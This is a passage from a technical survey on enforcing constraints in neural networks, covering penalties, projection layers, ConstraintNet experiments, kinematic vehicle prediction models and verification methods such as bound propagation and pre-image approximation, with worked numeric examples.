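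In the braking example, the training data would consist of images and braking forces, with no indication of whether the true distance is between 28 and 34 metres or between 50 and 60. If the program drew intervals at random, the same image would appear with both intervals and the same target force. The later layers would then have to compute that force from a number near 30 on one pass and near 55 on the next, so training would push the number away from representing distance.

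An outside source such as the radar avoids the random draw and gives sensible intervals, but it provides no target within them. If someone measures the distance for every training image, the program can add an error term for the activation itself, but then much of the activation's meaning comes from the measured labels, when the designer wanted it to come from the constraint.

The idea of assigning meanings to hidden units is old. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) describes KBANN, a system from around 1990 that turned hand-written rules into a network, with a hidden neuron for each intermediate conclusion. KBANN then added spare neurons, slightly perturbed the weights and trained the whole network on data. According to the survey, learning new rules often corrupted the original ones. Li and Srikumar's 2019 method also covers intermediate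 outputs. It adds a term to the score entering a neuron, and the term is large when a logical rule implies that the neuron should be active. The method applies only to "named neurons", whose meaning the task already supplies.

### Penalty, built-in layer or later correction

Instead of building φ into the network, a designer can add a penalty for violations to the training error, or train without the constraint and correct the result only when the system is in use.

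A penalty is the simplest to add. Suppose an output should not exceed 4 but the task error alone is lowest at 5. Above 4, training then minimises

(y − 5)² + λ·(y − 4)²,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at 4 + 1/(1 + λ), which is 4.5 for λ = 1 and 4.1 for λ = 9. No finite λ brings it down to 4. On new inputs the penalty is no longer there at all, and *DiffSlack* (2026) attributes its remaining effect to the choice of weight, the quality of the optimisation and how well the training data cover the inputs.

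Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Pinet*, add that replacing the constraint with a penalty leaves some problems with no solution. If every extra unit of output improves the objective by 1 and adds only 0.5 in penalty, increasing the output always helps, so no finite output is best. Schneider and Kuhn expect penalties to do worst in high dimensions, where the permitted set can be a negligible part of the space. This is a concern for hidden layers, which often have hundreds of coordinates.

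With a built-in layer, the output is in the set during both training and use, and training needs no weight to balance the constraint against the task. But the guarantee is only as good as the computation of φ. Grontas and colleagues stop their projection after a fixed number of steps, so any equations hold exactly but the inequalities hold only approximately. Schneider and Kuhn warn that stopping early can also harm training, because the gradient of the task error may work against the unfinished correction.

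Rounding errors can also cause outputs to violate the constraint. In *SLP-ProbHard*, Bekele and D'Oria (2026) tested layers whose outputs had to satisfy linear equations. With 97 outputs, 33 equations and 32-bit arithmetic, the rate of violations larger than 0.00001 was 0.40 for projection and 0.02 for a layer that, like ConstraintNet's, generates allowed points directly. In a smaller case, switching to 64-bit arithmetic cut the remaining discrepancies from roughly 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁵.

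A correction added only in use gives the same guarantee of membership. Training is cheaper, because it needs no solver, and the correction can go onto a network that already exists. The drawback is that training improves the raw output, while the system acts on the corrected one. Take the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and suppose that the cost to be minimised is

(y₁ − 4)² + 9·(y₂ − 2)².

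A network trained without the constraint learns to output (4, 2), where the loss is zero. Projection then moves this to the nearest permitted point, (3, 1), where the loss is 10. The permitted point with the lowest loss is (2.2, 1.8), where the loss is 3.6. Only a network trained through the projection can learn to allow for this difference, for example by producing the raw point (3.2, 2.8), which projects to (2.2, 1.8).

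The mismatch does not cause this damage when the error is simply the distance from a true answer inside a convex set, because projection onto the set never increases that distance. It is most harmful when the network optimises some other objective, as controllers and planners do.

Correcting a hidden layer's output only after training also disrupts the layers that follow. In an ordinary braking network, the hidden number might range from −3 to 5 and have nothing to do with metres. Clipping it to the interval from 28 to 34 would turn it into 28 for every image. The later layers would then compute the same braking force every time, from a value that never occurred in training.

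### What recent comparisons found

In *ENFORCE* (2025), Lastrucci and Schweidtmann compared a penalty with a hard projection on a regression task with upper and lower bounds. A penalty with a weight of 1 removed all violations of the lower bound and reduced those of the upper bound to 4 per cent. It also lowered the normalised prediction error from 7.84 to 6.86 per cent, so it was useful even though it didn't guarantee that the bounds would be met. The hard projection was about as accurate and met the bounds to within a small tolerance.

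Grontas and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch. They trained one network with a penalty and projected its output only in use, and trained another through the projection. Both satisfied the constraints equally well. Relative to the best possible objective value, the average excess was 0.0218 when the projection was added after training and 0.0022 when it was part of training. The triangle example would lead us to expect this tenfold gap, since these were optimisation problems. They also point out that with a linear objective, adding the projection after training can fail completely, because a network trained without constraints would push its outputs towards infinity.

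*Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) deals with the same mismatch in a generative model, which turns random noise into a sample through a series of steps. It applies the projection during both training and sampling, and training differentiates through a fixed number of solver steps.

Bekele and D'Oria, however, found a case where correcting the predictions only after training worked best. They predicted how river flow is distributed over a season in seven Italian basins, using 532 training samples. In one version of the task, the predicted quantities had to satisfy non-linear equations. On a score for probabilistic forecasts, where lower is better, correcting after training scored 3.568, compared with 4.047 for generating permitted outputs directly and 4.177 for training through the correction. Correcting after training also gave more accurate uncertainty estimates. Its 90 per cent intervals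 contained the true value 82 per cent of the time, compared with 65 and 63 per cent for the other two methods.

The data set is small, and the correction was a five-step approximation, not an exact projection. Still, the result is not very surprising. Real flow curves always satisfy the equations, so a network that fits them well needs little correction, and training through an imperfect correction may only hinder learning.

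Researchers also disagree about when to turn on the projection. *Only Project Once* (2026) argues that gradients go wrong when the task loss is measured at the corrected point, and suggests that every method of this kind has the problem. It notes that two recent methods, SnareNet and ENFORCE, avoid the worst of it by fully enforcing the constraint only late in training. It instead proposes measuring the loss at the uncorrected point. Switching to the corrected point near the end of training brought virtually no further benefit in the settings the paper tested.

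Shang, Mehrabi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response*, compared four methods for setting hourly electricity prices that must lie in a fixed convex set. They simulated 486 households and trained on 90 days of Denver weather. The best method mixes a few learned price schedules with softmax weights. ConstraintNet uses the same formula to mix the set's corners, but here the points being mixed are learned, and training keeps each of them inside the set. This was the only method that consistently reduced peak demand compared with a flat price. A projection layer and a penalty that grows without limit near the boundary both gave erratic results, and on some days they made the peak worse. However, the paper describes the projection baseline in one place as added after unconstrained training and in another as part of training, so it is unclear which version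 produced the poor results.

A designer can also combine a penalty with a layer that enforces the constraint. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe classifiers whose final layer guarantees that the outputs obey logical rules, such as "every shark is a fish", while a matching loss helps the network use those rules.

### The facial landmark experiment

Brosowsky and colleagues tested ConstraintNet on locating the nose and both eyes in photographs from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 images that each show one face. They used 162,771 images for training, 19,867 for choosing settings and 19,961 for the final test, all cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. They built the network from ResNet50, a standard image network with about 50 layers, by replacing its last layer with one that produces z, adding φ after that layer, and inserting g(s) after the 22nd layer.

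They drew each box by taking the smallest rectangle around the three true landmarks and moving each side outwards by a random 20 to 60 pixels. A stricter version also required the eyes to be above the nose and the left eye to be left of the right eye. In two further tests, the network located only the nose, inside a random triangle or a sector of a circle around its true position. They drew the test sets the same way as the training sets.

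For comparison, they trained one network with a projection layer in place of φ, which also received g(s), and a plain ResNet50 with no constraint. For the three-landmark tasks, they tried five learning rates and then five batch sizes, and the same values worked best for every network. They stopped training when the validation error began to rise.

| Landmarks and constraint | Network | Mean squared error | Total training time (epochs) | Time for test set |
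|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose and eyes, box | ConstraintNet | 11.23 ± 0.16 | 15 h 55 min (53) | 33.2 s |
| Nose and eyes, box | Projection | 11.99 ± 0.35 | 20 h 17 min (38) | 64.8 s |
| Nose and eyes, box and relative positions | ConstraintNet | 9.70 ± 0.10 | 20 h 11 min (68) | 33.7 s |
| Nose and eyes, box and relative positions | Projection | 10.44 ± 0.25 | 24 h 52 min (47) | 67.5 s |
| Nose and eyes, none | ResNet50 | 17.42 ± 2.89 | 53 h 51 min (175) | 32.9 s |
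| Nose, triangle | ConstraintNet | 3.03 ± 0.05 | 12 h 52 min (44) | 34.2 s |
| Nose, triangle | Projection | 3.30 ± 0.08 | 55 h 29 min (28) | 295.5 s |
| Nose, sector | ConstraintNet | 6.33 ± 0.15 | 10 h 44 min (35) | 33.4 s |
| Nose, none | ResNet50 | 8.02 ± 0.67 | 20 h 19 min (67) | 32.9 s |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. The errors are averages over 30 test runs, with their standard deviations. These runs repeat the test, not the training, so the standard deviations don't show how much the results would change with different starting weights.

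The constraint layer adds almost no time to each epoch. ConstraintNet took about 18 minutes per epoch, the same as plain ResNet50, while projection took about 32 minutes for boxes and 119 for triangles. Projection needed fewer epochs, which Brosowsky attributes to the extra relation between s and z that ConstraintNet has to learn, but it was slower overall.

Part of this gap is due to the software of the time. The projection layer used the general-purpose solver of Agrawal and Amos. Grontas and colleagues have since built a much faster one. On a batch of 1,024 large problems with curved constraints, their layer took a median of 0.91 seconds, compared with 342 seconds for the older software.

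ConstraintNet is only slightly more accurate than projection. The table sums the squared errors of six coordinates, so ConstraintNet's 11.23 and projection's 11.99 both amount to about 1.4 pixels per coordinate. For boxes, the whole advantage comes from the horizontal position of the right eye, where ConstraintNet's error was 2.06 and projection's was 2.93. Projection was slightly better on the other five coordinates combined, at 9.06 against 9.17. With relative positions added, the advantage is spread more evenly, and ConstraintNet has the lower error on five of the six coordinates.

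Brosowsky suggests that the smooth φ suits gradient training better than projection, whose gradient can vanish outside the set. In Bekele and D'Oria's synthetic tests, direct generation also had lower error than projection, though sometimes only slightly. Its mean squared error was 5.09 against 5.57 when outputs had to be in ascending order, and 0.0320 against 0.0322 when they had to be proportions that sum to 1.

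The much larger gap to the unconstrained network is harder to interpret, because plain ResNet50 never received s. The boxes were drawn around the true landmarks, so s contains part of the answer. Someone who guessed, without looking at the photograph, that the outermost landmark lies 40 pixels inside each edge would typically be wrong by only about 12 pixels. The experiment did not include a ResNet50 that receives g(s) but has no φ, which would have been needed to separate the effect of this hint from that of enforcing the constraint.

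In all these networks, only the final layer was constrained. Applying φ to a hidden layer should take about as long for a set of the same kind and size. The accuracy figures don't show how accuracy would change, because both the sets and the errors were computed from true values of the constrained quantity.

Another test shows how differently the two constrained networks use s. Brosowsky joined two portraits into a single image and placed the box around the face on the left. Plain ResNet50, which had no box, located the landmarks of the face on the right. The projection network placed them on the left face but shifted noticeably towards the right one, and the shift disappeared only when a white rectangle covered most of the right face. ConstraintNet found the correct landmarks with both faces fully visible. The result comes from a single image, but it fits the way the networks were trained.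 ConstraintNet cannot be accurate without using s, whereas the projection network can mostly ignore s until its raw point falls outside the box.

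## What does a constraint on a hidden layer guarantee about the final output?

When φ sits in the middle of a network, the later layers d receive only points of C(s). The output therefore lies in the image of C(s), the set of everything that d can produce from it:

d(C(s)) = {d(v) : v lies in C(s)}.

This holds for every input and for any weights in the earlier layers.

In the braking network, the hidden distance v is constrained to between 28 and 34 metres. If the later layers compute a deceleration of 84/v m/s², every output lies between about 2.5 and 3.0 m/s². If they compute 10·(v − 28) instead, the same constraint allows any output from 0 to 60 m/s².

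A designer usually starts with a set P of acceptable outputs. The pre-image of P contains every activation that d maps into P. If C(s) lies entirely inside this pre-image, every output is acceptable, whatever the earlier weights are. Otherwise, some setting of the earlier weights gives an unacceptable output, provided φ can reach a point of C(s) outside the pre-image. For example, with a deceleration of 84/v and a limit of 2.8 m/s², the pre-image is v ≥ 30, so the interval from 28 to 34 fails because it includes values below 30.

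For a particular trained network, only the points that its earlier layers can reach need to lie in the pre-image. If those layers never produce a distance below 31 metres, the deceleration never exceeds 2.8. But proving that they never do would require analysing them for every possible image, and avoiding that analysis is much of the reason for having a constraint layer.

### Paths around the constrained layer

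With a bypass, the output becomes d(v, x) instead of d(v), and it can fall outside the image of C(s). Suppose a skip connection adds a learned term g(x) to the deceleration, which becomes 84/v + g(x). The hidden distance v still lies between 28 and 34 metres, so 84/v still lies between about 2.5 and 3.0, but adding g(x) can take the deceleration outside that range.

ResNet50, the image network in the facial landmark experiment, consists mostly of blocks that add their result to their own input. If φ constrains only a block's result r, the block passes on u + φ(r), where u is the block's input. This sum can take any value because u is unconstrained. Applying φ after the addition stops u from bypassing the constraint, as long as no other connection skips that point.

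A designer can also keep the bypass and limit what it carries. If g(x) always lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the deceleration lies between about 2.3 and 3.2. A proof then has to cover C(s) together with the range of every other input to the later layers.

### Later layers with known equations

The image is easiest to work out when the later layers are fixed equations. Suppose the constrained activation is a car's acceleration a, C(s) is the interval from −3 to 1 m/s², and the car is moving at 20 m/s. The later layers compute

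speed = 20 + a·t and distance = 20·t + a·t²/2.

After 2 seconds, the speed is between 14 and 22 m/s and the car has travelled between 34 and 42 metres. These limits also hold if the acceleration varies within the interval, because more acceleration at any moment never reduces either quantity.

The image fills only part of the rectangle described by the two ranges. A car that has travelled 34 metres must have braked at 3 m/s² throughout, so its speed must be 14 m/s, not 22. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² for one second and then accelerates at 1 m/s² for another, it reaches 18 m/s after 36 metres. In the opposite order, it reaches the same speed after 40 metres.

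With equations this simple, the designer can also work backwards from a limit on distance to a limit on acceleration. If the car starts at 20 m/s, may travel at most 38 metres in 2 seconds, and has constant acceleration, then 40 + 2a ≤ 38, so a must be at most −1. At a starting speed of 21 m/s, the limit becomes −2. The starting speed bypasses the constrained layer and enters the later layers directly, so the admissible set has to change with it, and the guarantee depends on measuring the speed accurately. If the car is moving at 21 m/s when the sensor reads 20, an acceleration of −1 takes it 40 metres instead of the permitted 38.

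*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) works backwards through a whole autonomous system. It leaves the camera network out of the analysis and computes which sequences of that network's outputs would keep the rest of the system safe. These conditions are the weakest possible, meaning they admit every network that would be safe in that position. This is a pre-image calculation extended over time. The camera network's output is the constrained quantity, and the rest of the system takes the place of d. The case study comes from autonomous aircraft.

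#### The kinematic layer

Several groups have built vehicle prediction networks with fixed equations at the end. The layer that clips steering and acceleration, mentioned at the start as an example of a fixed set, comes from Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*. Their network reads an overhead image of the scene and predicts where a nearby vehicle will be over the next 6 seconds. For each of 60 time steps, the learned layers produce an acceleration a and a steering angle γ. The network clips these to at most 8 m/s² and 45 degrees in either direction, and then updates the vehicle's position (x, y), heading ψ and speed v at the following rates:

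- β = arctan(l_r·tan γ / (l_f + l_r))
- rate of change of x = v·cos(ψ + β)
- rate of change of y = v·sin(ψ + β)
- rate of change of ψ = v·sin β / l_r
- rate of change of v = a

Here l_f and l_r are the distances from the vehicle's centre to its front and rear wheels, and β is the angle between its heading and its direction of travel. The equations have no learnable weights but are differentiable, so the network can be trained by comparing only predicted and true positions, without labels for acceleration or steering.

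Limiting the steering angle sets a minimum turning radius for the predicted path, whatever the network's input. The vehicle moves at v metres per second and its heading changes at v·sin β / l_r radians per second, so its turning radius is the ratio of the two, l_r / sin β, which doesn't depend on speed. If both axles are 1.4 metres from the centre, a steering limit of 45 degrees gives a minimum radius of about 3.1 metres.

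Cui and colleagues trained and tested on 240 hours of driving, which gave 7.8 million data points. They counted a predicted path as infeasible if it turned too tightly at any point. The errors below are for predictions 6 seconds ahead.

| What the network predicts | Position error (m) | Heading error (degrees) | Infeasible paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, no constraint | 4.25 | 7.69 | 26.0% |
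| Positions one after another, with an extra recurrent layer | 4.25 | 7.20 | 22.9% |
| Positions and headings, no constraint | 4.32 | 7.09 | 20.7% |
| Inputs to a simpler motion model | 4.61 | 8.68 | 0% |
| Acceleration and steering, with the kinematic layer | 4.21 | 4.92 | 0% |

The headings improve a lot and the positions hardly at all. This is partly because the network in the top row has no heading output, so Cui and colleagues calculated its headings from successive positions, which works badly for slow vehicles. The simpler motion model also guarantees feasible paths, but it has larger errors than the unconstrained networks. A fixed later part that rules out too much makes predictions worse.

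Even with the better model, the set of possible outputs is very large. Over 6 seconds, an acceleration of 8 m/s² changes the speed by 48 m/s, and the equations don't stop the speed from falling below zero. For a car driving straight ahead at 20 m/s, the constraint allows any final position from about 260 metres ahead to about 20 metres behind. Most of these positions are feasible for a car but very unlikely in traffic, so the accuracy has to come from training.

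#### Mixing curves on a racetrack

Karle, Török and colleagues (2022), in *MixNet*, predict the paths of rival cars in autonomous racing. Their constrained activation is a list of four softmax weights. The later layers use them to average four curves around the circuit: the left edge, the right edge, the centreline and a racing line computed in advance. At a point where the track is 12 metres wide, these curves might lie 0, 12, 6 and 3 metres from the left edge. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 then put the car 5.1 metres from the left edge. An average of points between the edges is also between the edges, so the path always stays on the track. (Other weights give the same 5.1 metres, so the position does not determine the weights.)

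In simulated races, MixNet's average error was 4.91 metres, compared with 5.36 for a network with the same earlier layers and an unconstrained recurrent output. This difference is poor evidence that the constraint itself reduces error, because the sideways errors, which the mixing of curves affects, were nearly equal. MixNet's advantage was in the direction of travel, where it takes the car's current speed from a separate tracking system.

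Karle and colleagues also tested the networks with noisy position measurements. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1 metre in both directions, MixNet's error rose by 13.4 per cent and the other network's by 21.2 per cent. At half a metre, however, MixNet's error rose more than the other network's, by 6.5 per cent compared with 4.6 per cent.

Three further steps can change the path after the softmax layer, and the averaging argument doesn't cover these changes. If the path starts too far from the car's current position, the program shifts the first second of the path or replaces the whole path with one parallel to the track edges. A set of rules also moves the path sideways when one car is likely to overtake another. A parallel path that starts on the track stays on it, but a path moved sideways is guaranteed to stay on the track only if the rules limit how far it can move.

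#### Fixed equations with a soft constraint

In *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction*, Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch (2025) also place a motion model without learnable weights after the learned layers. They limit the acceleration only through a penalty in training, which is a soft constraint. Without the penalty, the network's largest predicted acceleration in each test scene ranged from −34 to 138 m/s², the latter about 14 times the acceleration of gravity. With the penalty, it ranged from −1.23 to 5.37 m/s².

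Such absurd values can occur inside a network whose predicted paths look reasonable. An acceleration of 138 m/s² for a tenth of a second adds 13.8 m/s to the speed. If the next step subtracts it again, the car ends up only about 1.4 metres from where it would have been. Training that compares only positions penalizes such an error only slightly, so it may not remove it.

The motion model improved accuracy: the best version had an average error of 1.60 metres over 3 seconds, compared with 2.2 metres when the same learned layers predicted positions directly. But the range of −1.23 to 5.37 describes one set of test scenes and is not a bound on what the network can produce. Clipping, as in the kinematic layer, would provide a bound. Fertig and colleagues describe earlier hybrid models, including that of Cui and colleagues, as leaving the accelerations unbounded, which overlooks the clipping.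 As printed, the penalty adds 1 for each time step with a value out of range, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The implementation presumably uses something smoother.

### Bounds for learned later layers

If the later layers are learned, their weights are known only after training, and there may be millions of them. The output range is still easy to find if the hidden layer is constrained to a set with flat sides and only a single linear layer follows, because the extreme outputs occur at the set's corners. On the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the output v₁ − 0.5·v₂ takes the values 0, 2 and −1 at the corners, so its range is −1 to 2.

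One ReLU is enough to make this harder. Consider

y = max(0, v₁ − v₂) + 0.5·v₂

on the same triangle. Where v₁ is larger than v₂, y equals v₁ − 0.5·v₂, which reaches 2 at the corner (2, 0). Elsewhere it equals 0.5·v₂, which is at most 1. The exact range is therefore 0 to 2. This case-by-case calculation becomes impractical with many ReLUs, because each one can double the number of cases.

#### Lipschitz bounds

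A cruder method uses only how steep the later layers can be. A function d has a Lipschitz bound K if

‖d(v) − d(w)‖ ≤ K·‖v − w‖ for all v and w.

If C(s) fits inside a ball with centre c and radius r, every output lies within K·r of d(c). For a network of ordinary layers, multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector gives a valid K. In the example, the first layer computes v₁ − v₂ and v₂ and stretches vectors by at most 1.62. ReLU doesn't stretch them, and the final weighted sum stretches them by at most 1.12, so K = 1.81. The triangle fits in a circle around (1, 1) with radius 1.41, and the output at the centre is 0.5, so the guaranteed range is −2.1 to 3.1, more than twice as wide as the true range. The smallest valid K, about 1.12, would give −1.1 to 2.1, but finding the smallest K for a large network is computationally hard.

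In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the stretching factors small throughout training. A small image classifier with a bound of 15.2 was as accurate as an ordinary one with a bound of about 7,600. But a transformer language model with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 correctly predicted only 21 per cent of the words or word pieces in internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, the bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be useful for any admissible set of practical size.

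These bounds cover whole networks. A bound on the later layers alone would usually be smaller, because it multiplies fewer factors. The enormous bound describes the worst case, which a guarantee has to cover, but that case is far from the network's usual behaviour. On one batch of text, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

#### Bound propagation

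A second family of methods follows the set through the layers. The simplest is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. It first encloses the triangle in a square, where v₁ and v₂ each run from 0 to 2. Then v₁ − v₂ runs from −2 to 2, the ReLU's output from 0 to 2, and 0.5·v₂ from 0 to 1. The calculated range of y is therefore 0 to 3. The upper limit is too high because the ReLU outputs 2 only when v₂ is 0, while 0.5·v₂ reaches 1 only when v₂ is 2.

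Linear relaxation avoids this by carrying formulas forward. While z = v₁ − v₂ runs from −2 to 2, the graph of max(0, z) lies on or below the straight line between its end points, which is z/2 + 1. Substituting this line gives

y ≤ (v₁ − v₂)/2 + 1 + v₂/2 = v₁/2 + 1,

which is at most 2. The two occurrences of v₂ have cancelled, and the bound is exact. In larger networks, the lines usually leave gaps. A tool can then split the set according to whether a particular ReLU's input is positive or negative. In each part that ReLU is exactly linear, so the bounds tighten, at the cost of more parts to check.

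*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with splitting and runs on graphics processors. The benchmark networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, but difficulty depends on the set of inputs as well as the network's size. The vision transformers had only 2 or 3 layers and about 70,000 weights, and the task allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. A verifier that starts at a hidden layer has fewer layers to analyze, but C(s) may be far larger than the set produced by such small changes to an image, and bounds tend to loosen as the starting set grows.

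#### Starting at the hidden layer

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried this on a network from Audi that uses camera images to predict the next point for a car to steer towards. Their argument has two premises: every activation the network can produce at some hidden layer lies in a set S, and no point in S leads to a forbidden output. If both are true, the network never produces a forbidden output. Proving the second premise involves only the last few layers.

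The first premise was the difficulty, because a set calculated from all possible images, including pure noise, was too large to be useful. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron on the training data and used these ranges as S. A monitor raises a warning whenever a new image produces a value outside them. These ranges were often still too loose, so in some cases the researchers also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

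*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, a 2023 overview of such monitors, notes that this makes verification much simpler, but that the safety guarantee applies only while the activations stay within the monitored ranges. A constraint layer removes that condition, because if φ maps every activation into S, the first premise is true by construction. However, the designer loses the monitor's warning unless they also record when φ has had to move a point.

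The Audi study also considered rules that connect the output to the input. An image calculation can prove "never steer far left", but not "never steer far left when the road bends right", because a set of activations does not show which images produced them. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the same hidden layer to recognise roads that bend right, and analysed only the activations it classified as coming from such roads. Under the monitored assumption, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on these roads, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight on.

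The proof also depends on the classifier, because the analysis leaves out any image in which the classifier misses a bend. For some properties, such as traffic in the neighbouring lane, classifiers on layers close to the output did barely better than chance. With a moving constraint, the designer can also include such a condition through s. If a map supplies the direction of the bend as part of s, the designer can use a different admissible set for each direction and verify each one separately.

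### Choosing the set or the weights to fit the requirement

Bounds on the image show whether a given set is small enough, but the designer needs the pre-image to choose the set. Suppose the output in the triangle example must not exceed 1. The corner (2, 0) gives 2, so the full triangle is too large. The pre-image is the part of the triangle where v₁ − 0.5·v₂ ≤ 1, a four-sided shape with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (4/3, 2/3) and (0, 2). It covers five sixths of the triangle, and a layer that mixes corners could use it as its admissible set.

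Computing an exact pre-image is intractable for large networks, so *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) approximates it. The approximation must lie inside the true pre-image so that every point in it is guaranteed to lead to an acceptable output. The paper's program, PREMAP2, finds such regions with linear relaxation. In the example, the bound y ≤ v₁/2 + 1 proves y ≤ 1 only where v₁ is 0, on the left side of the triangle. Splitting the triangle along the line v₁ = v₂ makes the formulas exact in both halves, and together they give the whole four-sided shape.

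Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on small controllers and on classifiers for 32-by-32-pixel images, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. One classifier had three layers of 300 neurons, a plausible size for the later part of a larger network. PREMAP2 was at least ten times as fast as its predecessor on the control tasks, and it finished about three times as many of the harder image problems within the limit.

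*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, by Kotha, Brix and colleagues, presents a method for finding a region that contains every input that could lead to a given set of outputs (the pre-image of that set). The method can compute bounds at any intermediate layer. Applying it to the forbidden outputs gives a region that C(s) must avoid. On a benchmark that traces a small controller's states back from an obstacle, the region was 1.46 times the size of the true pre-image, compared with about 4,000 times for the previous method.

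A pre-image depends on the weights of the later layers. If training continues after the designer has chosen C(s), the pre-image changes and the guarantee may no longer hold. The designer can freeze the later layers before computing the pre-image, or repeat the verification after training. In *DeepSaDe*, Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) instead choose the last layer's weights so that the requirement holds.

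DeepSaDe uses interval arithmetic on the known input ranges to calculate a box that contains every possible activation of the last hidden layer. At each training step, it looks for new weights for the final linear layer that satisfy the requirement everywhere in the box. It first tries a few steps along the gradient. If none of them works, it calls a solver to find weights that satisfy the requirement and, subject to that, fit as many training examples as it can. Ordinary gradient descent trains the other layers.

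One test requirement was that a household's predicted spending on going out be less than 5 per cent of its income. This relates the output to an input, so DeepSaDe copies the income to the last hidden layer through a skip connection. The proof still holds with this bypass because the box includes the range of incomes.

DeepSaDe satisfied the requirements on every prediction in all five tasks. On the household task, a network trained with a penalty satisfied them for 93.5 per cent of households, but for 97 per cent of households Goyal and colleagues could find a similar input for which the network violated them. The penalty network had a lower prediction error (30.5 against 38.4) and trained in about four minutes, while DeepSaDe took more than 28 hours. In a task that required reading four handwritten digits, DeepSaDe got all four right in 6.6 per cent of cases, compared with 23.9 per cent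 for an unconstrained network. When the task was to rank four kinds of sushi, DeepSaDe got 11.1 per cent of rankings entirely correct, compared with 4.1 per cent for a network trained with a penalty strong enough to enforce a consistent order.

After each solver step, gradient descent changes the earlier layers, which moves the box, so the guarantee no longer holds until the next solver step. Goyal and colleagues therefore keep only versions of the network saved just after the last layer's update. With a constraint layer in front of the last layer, the box would be C(s), and changes to the earlier weights could not move it.

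### What free later layers can undo

The cases so far assume that the later layers are fixed or have been checked. If training can choose them freely, constraining a hidden layer to a fixed set may not rule out any final outputs. For example, the later layers could learn the inverse of soft-radial projection. The same can happen with any convex set of full dimension, because a continuous function can map the whole space onto the set's interior and a continuous inverse can map it back. For the interval from 28 to 34, one such function is 28 + 6·sig(z), where sig is the sigmoid.

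Let ψ be such a squeezing function, and let d₀(h₀(x)) be any network without a constraint. Then

d₀(h₀(x)) = d₀(ψ⁻¹(ψ(h₀(x)))).

The earlier layers together with φ can compute ψ(h₀(x)), which always lies in the admissible set. The later layers can compute d₀(ψ⁻¹(v)), or approximate it as closely as desired. The constrained network then gives practically the same outputs as the unconstrained one, including any the designer hoped to exclude.

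Often an even simpler method works. Activations are bounded on real data, so the earlier layers can just shrink them. Suppose the true distance can be anything from 0 to 200 metres. The earlier layers can output 28 + 0.03·distance, which lies between 28 and 34. For a car 60 metres ahead, the hidden value is 29.8. The later layers subtract 28 and divide by 0.03 to recover the 60 metres, then compute the braking from that distance. The next layer's weights can absorb the subtraction and division, so no extra layer is needed. A small later part therefore gives little protection if its weights can be large. Rounding doesn't help much either, since ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has about 2.6 million different values between 28 and 34.

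This is consistent with the image result. The output still lies in d(C(s)), but training has produced a d that makes this image as large as the task requires. This doesn't imply that training will always undo a constraint. What the hidden values come to represent in practice is a separate question.

A constraint can be harder to undo when the allowed set moves with s. If all the sets share some region, the earlier layers can keep to that region, and the argument works as before. If there are just two separate intervals, the later layers can learn to stretch each one differently. But suppose the allowed set is an interval 6 metres wide that slides gradually from 0 to 200 metres as s changes, and the later layers do not receive s. If the right output stays the same while the interval slides, the hidden value has to move from one end of the range to the other. Unless it jumps, the later layers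 must give that same output for every value along the way, so they cannot give any other. The constraint therefore restricts networks whose earlier layers respond continuously to s.

#### Finite sets and smooth later layers

A codebook restricts the network more directly. If the admissible set has k entries and there is no bypass, the network can produce at most k different outputs for a given s, however large the later layers are. With the triangle's three corners as the codebook, the example function can return only 0, 1 or 2. The designer can find the exact image by running the later layers once for each entry, without relaxation or a solver.

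The limit weakens quickly when a layer uses several codebooks in parallel. Ten codebooks with 16 entries each allow 16¹⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Even a single small codebook may not restrict the final decision. A five-class classifier needs only five distinct outputs to predict any class, although it can no longer vary its confidence freely. Training also determines which output each entry produces, unless the designer fixes the later layers or checks the list of outputs.

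For a set with infinitely many points, the guarantee depends mostly on how steep the later layers can be. If the hidden interval is 6 metres wide, the later layers need an average slope of at least 8/6, or about 1.33 m/s² per metre, to produce the full range of decelerations from 0 to 8 m/s². If their Lipschitz bound is 0.1 m/s² per metre, the deceleration can vary by at most 0.6 m/s² within the interval, whatever the earlier layers do. That range could be 2.4 to 3.0 m/s² or 7.4 to 8.0 m/s², so the designer still has to run the later layers on at least one point of the interval to find out where it lies.

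## Does the constraint decide what the hidden values stand for?

Suppose a driver-assistance network has a hidden softmax layer with three weights. The designer has named them "pass", "cut in" and "brake", after three things the car in the next lane might do. The later layers turn the weights into a deceleration for the network's own car:

y = 0·pass + 3·cut in + 5·brake.

In one scene the weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so y is 2.6 m/s². If we swap the first two scores that enter the softmax, and also swap the coefficients 0 and 3 in the later layers, the weights become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but y is still 2.6 m/s². The output stays the same in every other scene too, so the training loss doesn't change. The weights are still positive and sum to 1, but the number named "pass" is now high when the car is about to cut in.

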